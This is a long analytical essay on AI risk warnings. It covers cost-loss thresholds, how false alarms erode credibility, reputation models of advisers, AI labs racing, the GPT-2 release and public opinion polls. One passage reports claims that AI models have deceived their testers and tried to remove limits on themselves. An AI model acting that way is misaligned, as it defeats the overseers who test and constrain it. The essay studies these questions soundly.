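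In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, outside researchers Ho and Berg (2025) found no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, partly because the existing tests did not measure practical laboratory skills. They still considered Anthropic "largely justified", because the tests suggested the danger was plausible and could not rule it out.

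In a larger laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, while the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of the internet group. But the AI group tended to get further through the steps, and in a later analysis of all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a range of uncertainty from 0.74 to 2.62. Only nine people completed the core tasks, too few for the trial to confirm the danger or rule it out.

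The same month, Holden Karnofsky, who led a redesign of Anthropic's safety policy, gave his personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that, nine months after the alarm, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He was unsure whether protecting the models against this kind of misuse had been worth all the effort.

The danger became clearer with later models. Anthropic judges that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The alarm may have been false for Opus 4, but it meant that safeguards were already in place when more dangerous models arrived. The precautions were also justified at the time, because they were a small burden compared with the possible loss, and so even a small probability of danger was enough. This is a stronger defence than pointing to later models,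 since almost any premature warning about an improving technology will eventually look wise.

### The Lemoine effect

In 2022 Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that LaMDA, one of the company's AI models, was sentient, and many people ridiculed him. *The Lemoine Effect*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), treats this as an example of a general pattern, in which the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI first, before the technology justifies it. Others correctly dismiss the alarm, but go on dismissing the same concern after the technology has improved.

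Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers have already become used to some warning signs, such as AI models deceiving their testers and trying to remove limits on themselves, because the first models to do these things were too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the danger to increase gradually, and think there may never be one event alarming enough to convince everyone. They want governments to act on ordinary warnings now.

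A premature alarm makes a later, sounder one less credible, but careful people can't prevent premature alarms by staying silent. Suppose that 100 people are watching AI independently and each has a 1% chance of wrongly raising a particular alarm. The chance that at least one of them will do so is 63%. If everyone else stays silent, the public will hear only from the person who got it wrong. The loss of credibility is therefore a better argument for careful early warnings than for silence. Someone could have said in 2022 that LaMDA was probably not sentient but that a later system might be, and explained what evidence would change their mind.

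The evidence that false alarms lead people to dismiss later warnings is a handful of anecdotes, and some cases don't fit. OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of how people might use it. Years later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos because it could find serious flaws in most of the world's important software. *Claude Mythos*, a review of the later model, describes GPT-2 as harmless but the original concern as highly reasonable, and it takes the danger from Mythos seriously. At least among people who follow AI closely, the false alarm over GPT-2 did not discredit the warning about Mythos.

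### Expensive precautions

The cost-loss rule still applies when precautions are expensive, but it no longer supports frequent alarms. If a precaution costs half as much as the loss it would prevent, it is justified only when the danger is at least 50% likely. The cost also includes side effects. Anthropic had committed to pausing development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but dropped that commitment in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report the company's argument that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead.

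Burdensome precautions can also distort the judgement of the people who decide whether to raise the alarm. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the abilities that would have required a pause, but does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. Supporters of early warning can reply that an alarm based on weak evidence can justify light precautions, with burdensome ones held back until the evidence is stronger. Anthropic's policy moved in this direction when the company gave up its commitment to pause but kept its ASL-3 safeguards.

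Precautions also often burden people other than those they protect. Closing Whakaari takes income from tour operators, while a missed eruption mainly threatens the lives of visitors and workers. A shepherd who could lose everything might want help at a 1% chance of a wolf, while neighbours with less at stake would come only at 10%. They could agree about the evidence and still disagree about when to raise the alarm. The rule gives a single answer only if someone adds up the costs and losses for everyone, and even then the neighbours may want compensation.

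### Alarms that share a mistake

The calculation of 99 tolerable false alarms assumes that each new alarm is as likely to be true as the last. That may not hold if the alarms all depend on the same theory. Suppose a warner's theory has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, each alarm has a 4% chance of being true, and if it is wrong, none will be. The first alarm then has a 2% chance of being true, which is above the 1% threshold. But each false alarm is evidence against the theory, and after 27 in a row the next alarm's chance of being true falls below 1%, so the warner should stop there rather than continue to 99.

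Supporters of early warning can answer that AI models keep changing, so a false alarm about a weak model is poor evidence that a warning about a stronger one is wrong. This is reasonable if they can point to a new ability that makes the danger more likely. Without such evidence, they could use the same argument to dismiss any number of false alarms.

Repeated alarms about the same evidence are easier to deal with because they can be combined. Ardid and colleagues turned the rapidly changing scores at the Whakaari volcano into longer alerts, which ended only after the score had stayed low for five days. With a threshold of 0.7, the alerts covered only 7.2% of days between 2015 and 2020, and these included the period before the fatal eruption.

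### Tiny probabilities and permanent alarm

For a large enough loss, the cost-loss rule seems to justify an alarm at almost any probability. If the loss would be a billion times the cost of the precaution, the threshold is one in a billion, which nobody can distinguish from zero in practice. The alarm would then sound constantly, on safe and dangerous days alike, and so carry no information. Any standing warning has this problem, including the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to catastrophe.

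A danger that is above the threshold every day warrants a permanent precaution. If there is always a wolf nearby, the villagers should build a fence, and the boy should call only when he sees something unusual. A 1% chance of harm is enough to justify a warning if the loss would be a hundred times the burden of the precaution, so the case for early warning does not depend on tiny probabilities. Arguments from tiny probabilities can also rule out precautions, since a precaution might itself have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe.

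### Alarms that weaken later ones

Roulston and Smith calculate that if false alarms reduce compliance, the best threshold may be well above C/L. Karnofsky expects that if one AI company paused before it could show that the risk was high, most people would see the pause as crying wolf.

Supporters of early warning reply that missed disasters damage trust too, and that warners can influence how people interpret false alarms. Ardid and colleagues suggest presenting volcano alerts more like fire-danger ratings, which indicate that the risk is higher than usual without predicting a fire. Some precautions also need little public trust. The ASL-3 filters work whether or not users believe the danger is real, so Anthropic can keep them running through many false alarms as long as its staff and customers tolerate the inconvenience. Public trust matters much more when a warner needs governments or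 the public to act, because they have to still believe the warner.

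## The case for warning rarely to protect credibility

People who favour rare warnings think each false alarm leaves less credibility for later warnings. Some people who worry about AI have concluded that their colleagues should demand stronger evidence before publicising an alarming result. Weather researchers' and economists' models of how audiences lose trust partly support the argument.

### Choosing a threshold for an audience that may not listen

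The cost-loss rule assumes that everyone who hears a warning acts on it. Roulston and Smith drop that assumption and introduce a compliance rate, q, the probability that people take the precaution when warned. Let c be the cost-loss ratio and w the threshold, meaning the probability of danger at which the forecaster warns. Suppose that the forecasts are reliable and that every probability from 0% to 100% comes up equally often. The expected cost, as a share of the possible loss, is then:

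J = 1/2 + qc(1 − w) − q(1 − w²)/2

The 1/2 is the average loss if nobody takes precautions, because under these assumptions the danger strikes on half the occasions. The forecaster warns on a share 1 − w of occasions, and a fraction q of the audience then takes precautions at cost c, which gives the term qc(1 − w). The last term is the loss those people avoid.

If the compliance rate q is the same at every warning threshold w, J is lowest when w equals the cost-loss ratio c, as in the ordinary cost-loss rule. But people may comply less when more of the alarms are false. Roulston and Smith start with the simplest assumption, q = w, so a forecaster who warns at 10% gets 10% compliance. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, this raises the best threshold from 10% to about 59%.

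| Policy, with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 | False alarm ratio | Compliance | Expected cost as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | none | none | 0.50 |
| Warn at 10%, and everyone complies | 45% | 100% | 0.095 |
| Warn at 10%, with q = w | 45% | 10% | 0.46 |
| Warn at 59%, with q = w | 21% | 59% | 0.33 |
| Take the precaution permanently | none | 100% | 0.10 |

Raising the threshold is clearly worthwhile here, but it recovers only about a third of the loss caused by the audience's distrust. A permanent precaution would do much better than any warning to this audience.

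When precautions cost very little, the best threshold under q = w is about 58%. Britain's national weather service, the Met Office, used a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather, and Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance could justify it. The similarity between the two figures is weak evidence for this, because they chose q = w for its simplicity and another curve would have given a different threshold.

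Their more general formula is q = w^λ, where λ (lambda) measures the strength of the cry-wolf effect. If λ is 0, everyone always complies. At a threshold of 30%, compliance is 79% if λ is 0.2, 30% if λ is 1 and 3% if λ is 3. Adjusting the threshold helps most when people are mildly intolerant of false alarms. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.01 and a λ of about 0.2, the best threshold is about 30%, which cuts the expected cost by more than half compared with warning at 1%.

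That result assumes that confident forecasts are common. For rare events, Roulston and Smith use a distribution in which high probabilities come up much less often than low ones. If the event happens on a tenth of occasions and the cost-loss ratio is still 0.01, their formulas give a best threshold of only about 6% for the mildly intolerant audience, and a saving of about 17%. If λ is 3, the best threshold is about 38%, but forecasts would reach it on only 2% of occasions, and only 6% of people would respond. The expected cost would fall by less than 1%. Anyone warning of an AI disaster is usually in a similar position, because they are hardly ever nearly certain and so can give little help to an audience that responds only to near-certainty.

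All these figures depend on a compliance curve that Roulston and Smith assumed rather than measured, and they call the real relationship "poorly understood". In the simplest case, q = w, compliance falls by two percentage points for each point that the false alarm ratio rises, and nobody responds once half the alarms are false. Roulston and Smith add that people may copy their neighbours or remember only recent false alarms, in which case the best threshold would keep changing. Studies of storms and other dangers have measured how people actually respond.

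### How much trust a false alarm should cost

Bayes' rule shows how much confidence a reasonable listener would lose after false alarms. Suppose that 40% of a reliable source's alarms come true, compared with 5% of a useless source's, and that a listener thinks a source is equally likely to be either kind. Each false alarm multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. Five false alarms in a row reduce the chance that it is reliable from 50% to about 9%.

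A listener who loses faith after five false alarms is therefore reasonable, but ignoring the sixth alarm may still be a mistake. Its chance of being true is about 8%, down from 22.5% for the first alarm, and if the disaster would do a hundred times as much harm as responding, any chance above 1% justifies a response. Trust can also recover quickly. An alarm from the reliable source is eight times as likely to be true, so one true alarm would bring the chance that the source is reliable back up to about 45%.

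A false alarm damages a warner's credibility more when the warner gave the event a higher probability. If a reliable source's alarms are supposed to come true 90% of the time, one false alarm harms its reputation about as much as five did in the example above. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* considers a theory that each new shipment of weapons to Ukraine carries a 2% chance of a Russian nuclear strike. If a rival theory puts the chance at zero and both theories start out equally likely, three shipments without a strike lower confidence in the alarming theory only from 50% to 48.5%. It would take about 114 to lower it to 9%.

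People who issue warnings can therefore protect their credibility by making weaker claims as well as by warning less often, if listeners remember what they claimed. But someone who always claims a 2% chance could be wrong for decades before anyone could tell.

### Warners whose motives are in doubt

Listeners also have to judge what a source wants. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone deciding whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. People can show they are reliable only through their conduct, so they gain by giving accurate information and building a reputation, which some later exploit. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study the management of secret intelligence sources, note that trust-building typically comes before exploitation in such models. A good record is therefore weaker evidence of good faith than it looks, especially when the next decision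 matters much more than the earlier ones.

False alarms are also weak evidence of bad faith. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to people whose private information is sometimes wrong. An insider who misleads investors can pass off a false announcement as an honest mistake, so the public never becomes certain that the insider is dishonest. Benabou and Laroque conclude that restricting insiders' trading may be necessary when honesty is hard to verify.

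Both models assume that honest sources tell the truth. Morris (2001) asks in *Political Correctness* whether they would. In the motivating example, a social scientist who is not racist concludes that affirmative action is a poor policy, but hesitates to say so for fear of looking racist and losing influence over later decisions. The same reasoning applies to an expert who sees signs of danger but doesn't want to look like an alarmist.

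In Morris's model, an adviser receives imperfect evidence and reports to a decision-maker, who later learns the truth. An honest adviser wants what the decision-maker wants. A biased one always wants to push the decision in one direction, here towards alarm. Suppose that the probability of danger is 50%, that the adviser's evidence is right 75% of the time, and that the decision-maker thinks the adviser is equally likely to be honest or biased. Suppose also that an honest adviser reports truthfully, while a biased one always warns. A warning from an adviser known to be honest would raise the probability of danger to 75%. A warning from this adviser raises it only to 58%, even if the adviser is honest, because a biased adviser would have warned regardless of the evidence.

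The decision-maker then revises the 50% chance that the adviser is honest.

| What the adviser reported | What happened | Chance that the adviser is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | The danger was real | 43% |
| Danger | The danger was not real | 20% |
| No danger | Either | 100% |

Even a correct warning damages the adviser's reputation, because a biased adviser would have given it too. An honest adviser who wants to be useful later therefore has a reason to report no danger despite evidence of it. Morris proves that if future decisions matter enough compared with the present one, the decision-maker learns nothing from either a warning or a report of no danger.

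In Morris's model, staying quiet about small dangers to save credibility for large ones defeats itself. Once listeners expect honest advisers to stay quiet in order to look unbiased, silence no longer shows that an adviser is honest. This problem arises even though the model guarantees a complete loss of information only when the present decision is relatively unimportant, which could be read as support for saving credibility. The listeners' suspicion does have some benefits, since it gives biased advisers a reason to exaggerate less and can reveal who they are.

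The result also depends on everyone knowing which way a biased adviser would lean. That is unclear for AI companies, which might exaggerate dangers to make their products seem powerful or play them down to avoid regulation. A New York legislator quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) complains that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Morris finds that when advisers might lean either way, honest reporting is still possible if there are only two possible messages. With a wider range of messages, advisers tend to choose ones in the middle. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, show that unbiased experts may even take the suspect position to improve their reputations. The theory gives good reasons to expect distortion, but it doesn't establish whether warnings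 will be too rare or too frequent.

*Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which some people rationed their advice. Leaders with private information about the returns on a joint venture recommended whether followers should invest, and the leaders often stood to gain more from investment than the followers did. Leaders sometimes passed up a chance to recommend a potentially profitable investment, and followers were then more likely to take their later recommendations. This is direct evidence that restraint can increase credibility, but these leaders only missed a profit by holding back, and a missed warning can do much more harm.

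Morris notes that concern for their reputations could keep advisers truthful if they could prove afterwards what they had seen. A false alarm would then do little harm, because listeners could confirm that the evidence had justified it. But according to *Self censorship of hard information*, people will hold back even verifiable evidence if they value their reputations and a biased person would be more likely to disclose it. One remedy is to commit in advance, as economists do when they list, before running a trial, the outcomes they will report. An AI company that publishes its alert thresholds before testing a model makes a similar commitment, so any alarm it raises looks less like a choice.

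### Two AI companies that doubt each other

The listener may also be a competitor. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference, describes two AI labs that each have a private early warning system. Each lab decides whether to run a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab that receives a warning may suspect that its rival is exaggerating the risk to slow it down.

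The model produces what its author calls a hysteresis trap (hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay in its old state after conditions have changed). Both labs fear losing their position in the race, so they set their thresholds for action too high, and even compelling warnings fail to bring about joint action. A simple example, separate from the model, shows how competition can do this. Suppose a safety project costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 100, but a lab that undertakes it alone also loses ground worth 9 units to its rival. The labs should act together once the risk reaches 1%, but a lab acting alone would wait until it reached 10%. Between those figures, both would be better off if both acted, but neither will go first.

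A lab could try to persuade its rival by disclosing its most frightening evidence. The model implies that this can backfire, because selective disclosure undermines trust in shared evidence. Suppose a lab runs 20 independent tests, each of which a dangerous model would fail half the time and a harmless one 5% of the time. If the lab announced beforehand which test it would publish, a failure on that test would be ten times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. If it instead picks a failure after seeing all 20 results, the rival should treat that failure as only about 1.6 times as likely from a dangerous model, because a harmless model would fail at least one test 64% of the time.

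A warning is most credible to a rival that is close to verifying the evidence for itself. A company far ahead of its competitors may therefore struggle most to convince them, since they have no comparable model to test. Trusted intermediaries might help. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general findings widely and giving the details only to trusted technical bodies. They also suggested legal protection for organisations that disclose a risk before they have a remedy, because these organisations may otherwise have strong reasons to suppress what they know.

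Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes another model of racing AI firms, in which disaster is certain if the firms trust each other too little. At intermediate levels of trust, greater transparency can at first make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. Even a fully credible warning may fail in a winner-takes-all race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a limited AI disaster would not slow such a race unless it changed what the competitors stood to gain or lose, for example by leading governments to make them liable for harm.

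### Crying wolf on purpose

People who worry about AI have also debated whether to cry wolf deliberately, by raising a full alarm over systems they know to be weak. In one retelling of the fable, the shepherds spot a wolf the size of a chihuahua. Those in favour of raising the alarm argue that villagers who ignore a tiny wolf will find it easier to ignore a slightly larger one, and so on up to full size. They add that the villagers get practice in responding if they come, and that if they don't, the shepherds can point to the failure when arguing for better defences.

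Opponents reply that villagers understand "wolf" to mean an animal that could eat the flock, so when they find a chihuahua, they will decide that the shepherds lied. A deeper objection is that people who choose their words for effect lose the ability to tell each other what they really think. The Bayesian calculation supports the opponents, because an alarm that someone would raise over a small danger as readily as over a large one gives listeners no information about which they face.

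The shepherds could instead report a very small wolf, explain why they expect it to grow and propose a specific response, which would keep most of the advantages of calling out. Practice doesn't require deception either, since people take part in fire drills without believing the building is on fire.

### Silence can mislead too

Listeners draw conclusions from silence as well as from alarms. In the earlier worked example, where 2% of occasions involved real danger, the best threshold was 0.27, which left about a 0.4% chance of danger when no alarm sounded. Suppose an institute quietly raises its threshold to 3.34 to avoid embarrassment. It will hardly ever raise a false alarm, but the chance of danger when it is silent will rise to about 1.9%. Listeners who still assume the old threshold will underestimate that danger by a factor of about five and skip precautions they would have wanted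 to take. The institute could prevent this by announcing the change.

Warners who stay silent also have no chance to earn trust if, as in Sobel's model, they can demonstrate reliability only through their conduct. In the Bayesian example, one true alarm makes up for four false ones, so a warner with any skill may gain more by warning than by staying silent.

Warning rarely to protect credibility makes sense only if there will be a recognisable moment to use that credibility. If the danger grows gradually, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect in *The Lemoine Effect*, people who hold off until the danger is unmistakable may wait too long.

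Katja Grace, who writes the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, objects to the assumption that people should get only one chance to raise the alarm. Grace accepts that audiences need some way to hold habitual alarmists to account, and proposes keeping detailed records of people's predictions and scoring them. Someone who gave many low probabilities would score well if the events happened as often as predicted. Scoring would work best for small, frequent events such as test results and security incidents, because nobody can build a track record on catastrophes.

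## The case that AI alarms mostly serve those who raise them

Judging people by the accuracy of their predictions takes years. Meanwhile, listeners can ask what people who raise alarms stand to gain, and some critics of the AI industry think self-interest explains most of the industry's alarms.

Their argument drew attention in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and was leaving the industry. Coxon accused both companies of racing towards a self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argued that their safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure they faced, though he did not call it fake. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research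 on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), agreed with Coxon. Hubinger personally estimated the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10%.

### Alarm as advertising

Coxon had insisted that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt". In a Fortune commentary, *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) replied that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering selling shares to the public at enormous valuations. Investors who pay that much want the most powerful technology in history, and few things sound more powerful than a product that could end civilisation. Customers may also conclude that such a product can handle everyday tasks such as email.

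Jones (2026) makes a harsher version of this case in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, published by the campaign group Pull the Plug. Jones calls the warnings "criti-hype", meaning the promotion of a technology by criticising it in exaggerated terms. Jones complains that Coxon and Hubinger offered no evidence, and that journalists repeated their round numbers and gave the industry publicity that other companies would pay a lot for. Talk of extinction may also distract people from everyday harms such as copyright theft and bias, or lead to regulations that burden a company's rivals. The companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders struggle to check what they say.

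People who raise alarms also lose little when they are wrong. Jones lists years of alarms about lost jobs and loss of control, after which the same people kept making predictions. Hubinger's estimate will be hard to test even in 2036. If a listener starts out thinking that a 10% risk and no risk at all are equally likely, ten years of survival would lower their confidence in the 10% figure only from 50% to about 47%.

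If the critics are right about motives, the warnings are weak evidence of danger, but they are not evidence of safety. Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real. A warning from a disinterested expert who warns of 80% of real dangers and 8% of nonexistent ones could raise that estimate to 53%. A warning from a company that warns of 90% of real dangers and 60% of nonexistent ones could raise it only to 14%, and a warning from a company that always warns would leave it at 10%. Neither critic claims that self-interested warnings show AI is safe. Serazio accepts that the risks can be real, and Jones takes seriously the possibility that AI could build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

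### Where the sales theory fits badly

Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the warners intend them to, so proof of their sincerity would not refute him. His claim depends on whether frightening people sells AI, and he offers no sales or investment figures to show that it does. The warnings may impress investors but put off the public. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. That support is unwelcome for an industry that wants to avoid regulation, though it would be less so for a company that expected new rules to hurt its rivals more.

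Businesses have more often used fear against a competitor's product than to promote their own. In the 1880s, Thomas Edison, who had invested in direct current, campaigned to convince Americans that his rival's alternating current was deadly. This precedent better supports the charge that AI companies raise alarms to get rules that hold back their rivals than the charge that they do it to advertise their own product.

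The theory also doesn't easily explain what Coxon and Hubinger did. Coxon gave up a job at a leading company and a career in the industry, although insiders who leave may still gain attention or keep shares. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one, which a company would be unlikely to say if it were trying to reassure customers.

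The fear also predates the AI industry. ABC News recounts that the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and that Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning less than a decade later. Neither had an AI product to sell, so their warnings show that people can arrive at the idea without a commercial reason, though not that the danger is real.

### What OpenAI said about GPT-2

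People who accuse the industry of crying wolf often cite GPT-2, the text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and at first declined to release in full. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four possible abuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam. It did not predict how common they would be or when they would begin. OpenAI called its release decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and promised to discuss it again in six months. The company acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model.

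The words "too dangerous to release" do not appear in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, though many people remember the company using them. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging the company to publish the model, uses the phrase to describe the media coverage.

People suspected OpenAI's motives almost immediately. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern, discusses accusations that the company was seeking hype. The former intern, who had searched a 2016 model's output for a single plausible sentence, was nevertheless shocked by how well GPT-2 wrote. The digital rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up. It thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better, whether or not it was right to withhold the model.

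The version OpenAI published in February was 8% the size of the full model. According to MIT Technology Review, the company revised its position in May and began what it called a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions. It released the full model nine months after the announcement.

### Whether GPT-2 was a false alarm

During those months, OpenAI's staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report finding people who discussed misuse but no direct misuse. These people showed little technical understanding, and their discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues think media attention had prompted the discussion, so the warning may have briefly interested the people it was about.

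Outside researchers confirmed that misuse was possible. A centre at the Middlebury Institute that studies extremism trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, and a version half the size scored 6.72. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Others were catching up anyway. A student in Munich reproduced GPT-2 but decided not to publish it, and a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

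It is fair to call the fear that unskilled people would soon misuse GPT-2 a false alarm. Solaiman and colleagues concede that threats from such people were "not as immediate as we previously thought". Their monitoring could not have detected a skilled criminal group or a government, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model. The broader forecast that language models would make fake text cheap to produce was correct. OpenAI had also written that it expected its concerns to grow over time.

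The episode therefore only partly supports the critics' case. OpenAI overestimated a near-term danger and got a great deal of publicity. But it also stated its doubts, set a date for a review and released the model when evidence of misuse did not appear. Two other groups, the company Hugging Face and the researchers behind a similar model called GROVER, also held back large models that year. They may have shared OpenAI's concern or copied its example.

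### Predictions of harm

People who defend AI safety advocates reply that accusers seldom cite a specific prediction of catastrophe that has failed. The best-known warnings of 2023 contain no dates. In one, an open letter, Elon Musk and others called for a pause in developing systems more powerful than those of the time. They were warning about what later models might do, so the warning could not be refuted by showing that existing models were harmless. The same year Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so the prediction cannot fail until 2043.

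This defence is accurate but a little convenient, because a warning about unspecified later models can never be proved wrong. Some people who give such warnings, including Yudkowsky, have repeatedly refused to give dates. But some of the defenders say it would be fair to accuse them of crying wolf if AI capable of overpowering humanity has not appeared within about ten years.

Advocates have also made mistakes in the rules they proposed. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, called for strict safety rules for models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations. Meta had already exceeded that figure with Llama 2, a model that anyone could download, and no disaster followed. Opponents understandably count the proposal as an alarm, although proposing a rule is different from forecasting a catastrophe.

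Some forecasts of harm were wrong. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, reports that Hinton admitted his predictions about AI and radiology jobs had not come true. But Jones's statement that none of the industry's alarms has come to pass is too sweeping. AI models broke into other organisations' systems in July 2026. According to ABC News, Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers had used its AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. These events are far less serious than extinction, but people had warned of such events.

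### Predictions of capability

Forecasts of what AI would be able to do have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most people's forecasts, yet AI reached 94% by September.

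The largest miss was also in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Dismissing their forecasts as sales talk would have been a much bigger error than believing them. Todd is not a neutral judge. He argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to include. But he also counts his own misses, and the gaps are too large for his choice of examples to explain them all.

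In signal detection terms, most errors about capability were misses, but this does not vindicate predictions of harm. AI's abilities grew faster than almost anyone expected, yet Todd finds no large effect on jobs or economic output so far. A catastrophe would also require someone to misuse a more capable model, or the model to act against people's wishes, and the defences to then fail. Still, anyone who dismissed a danger only because they thought the necessary abilities were decades away should reconsider.

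### Has the public stopped listening?

Polls from 2026 show a great deal of concern about AI, whereas one might expect little if repeated alarms had exhausted the public. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys with randomly chosen participants and finds more negative than positive views in every one. In a Pew survey that June, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. That ratio had risen from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

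The wording of a survey question matters, since people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

Hendershott (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried AI*, explains that many people dismiss warnings about AI because of earlier warnings about the climate, the pandemic and cryptocurrency. She gives the example of her own century-old house on the shore, which the sea has not submerged. AI researchers did not issue any of those warnings, so they could lose this audience without raising a false alarm themselves.

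Polls cannot isolate the effect of repeated warnings, because nobody knows what the same people would have thought without them. AI also changed while the warnings accumulated. If new abilities and incidents raised concern by 15 percentage points and weariness lowered it by 10, a poll would show a five-point rise and no sign of weariness. The effect of the September warnings is also unclear. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February, and Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports 64% in an AP-NORC poll published in October. The warnings may have had no effect, opposing effects may have cancelled out, or differences between the two polls may have hidden a change.

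Concern is also different from compliance. Researchers can count how many people leave their homes after a flood warning, but AI warnings seldom ask the public to do anything in particular, so there is usually no action to count. A better test would show a list of failed AI warnings to some participants, chosen at random, then give all participants a new warning and compare how many in each group took a specific step, such as writing to a legislator.

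### When to believe an interested party

A listener who distrusts a company's motives can look for actions the company would be unlikely to take if the danger were not real. Suppose a company would accept an expensive delay half the time if a danger were real, but only 5% of the time if it weren't. Seeing the delay would raise the listener's estimate of the chance of danger from 10% to 53%, as much as the disinterested expert's warning did. Withholding GPT-2 was a weak signal because OpenAI was not selling the model and so gave up little revenue. Delaying Astra, a commercial product, was a stronger one, though the company also got headlines from it. Listeners learn less from Amodei's calls for the industry to slow down than they would if Anthropic slowed down first.

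Outsiders can also check some claims. The researchers at Middlebury and Cornell tested what GPT-2 could do, which made OpenAI's account of its abilities more credible, though they could not show that anyone would misuse it. Checks are most useful when outsiders choose the tests and can publish results that embarrass the company. Nobody can verify Hubinger's 10% in this way, but independent experts could examine whatever plans Anthropic has for controlling superintelligence and judge whether he is right that they are inadequate.

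Someone who raises an alarm can also say in advance what would show it was wrong. In 2019 OpenAI set a date for its review but did not say how much misuse would have justified its fears, so supporters and critics could both claim that the result supported them. Hubinger could name events that he expects by 2028 only if AI is heading for catastrophe. If they did not happen, he would have to lower his estimate, and listeners could judge it before 2036.

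## The case for stating probabilities instead of raising alarms

Anyone who raises an alarm has judged both how likely the danger is and how likely it must be before people should act. Some people think warners should publish only the probability and let listeners set their own threshold for acting. Suppose an institute announces a 5% chance that criminals will use a new AI model to attack small organisations. A clinic that could lose a hundred times the cost of a precaution should act on any chance above 1%, so 5% is enough. A shop that could lose only ten times the cost should wait until the chance reaches 10%.

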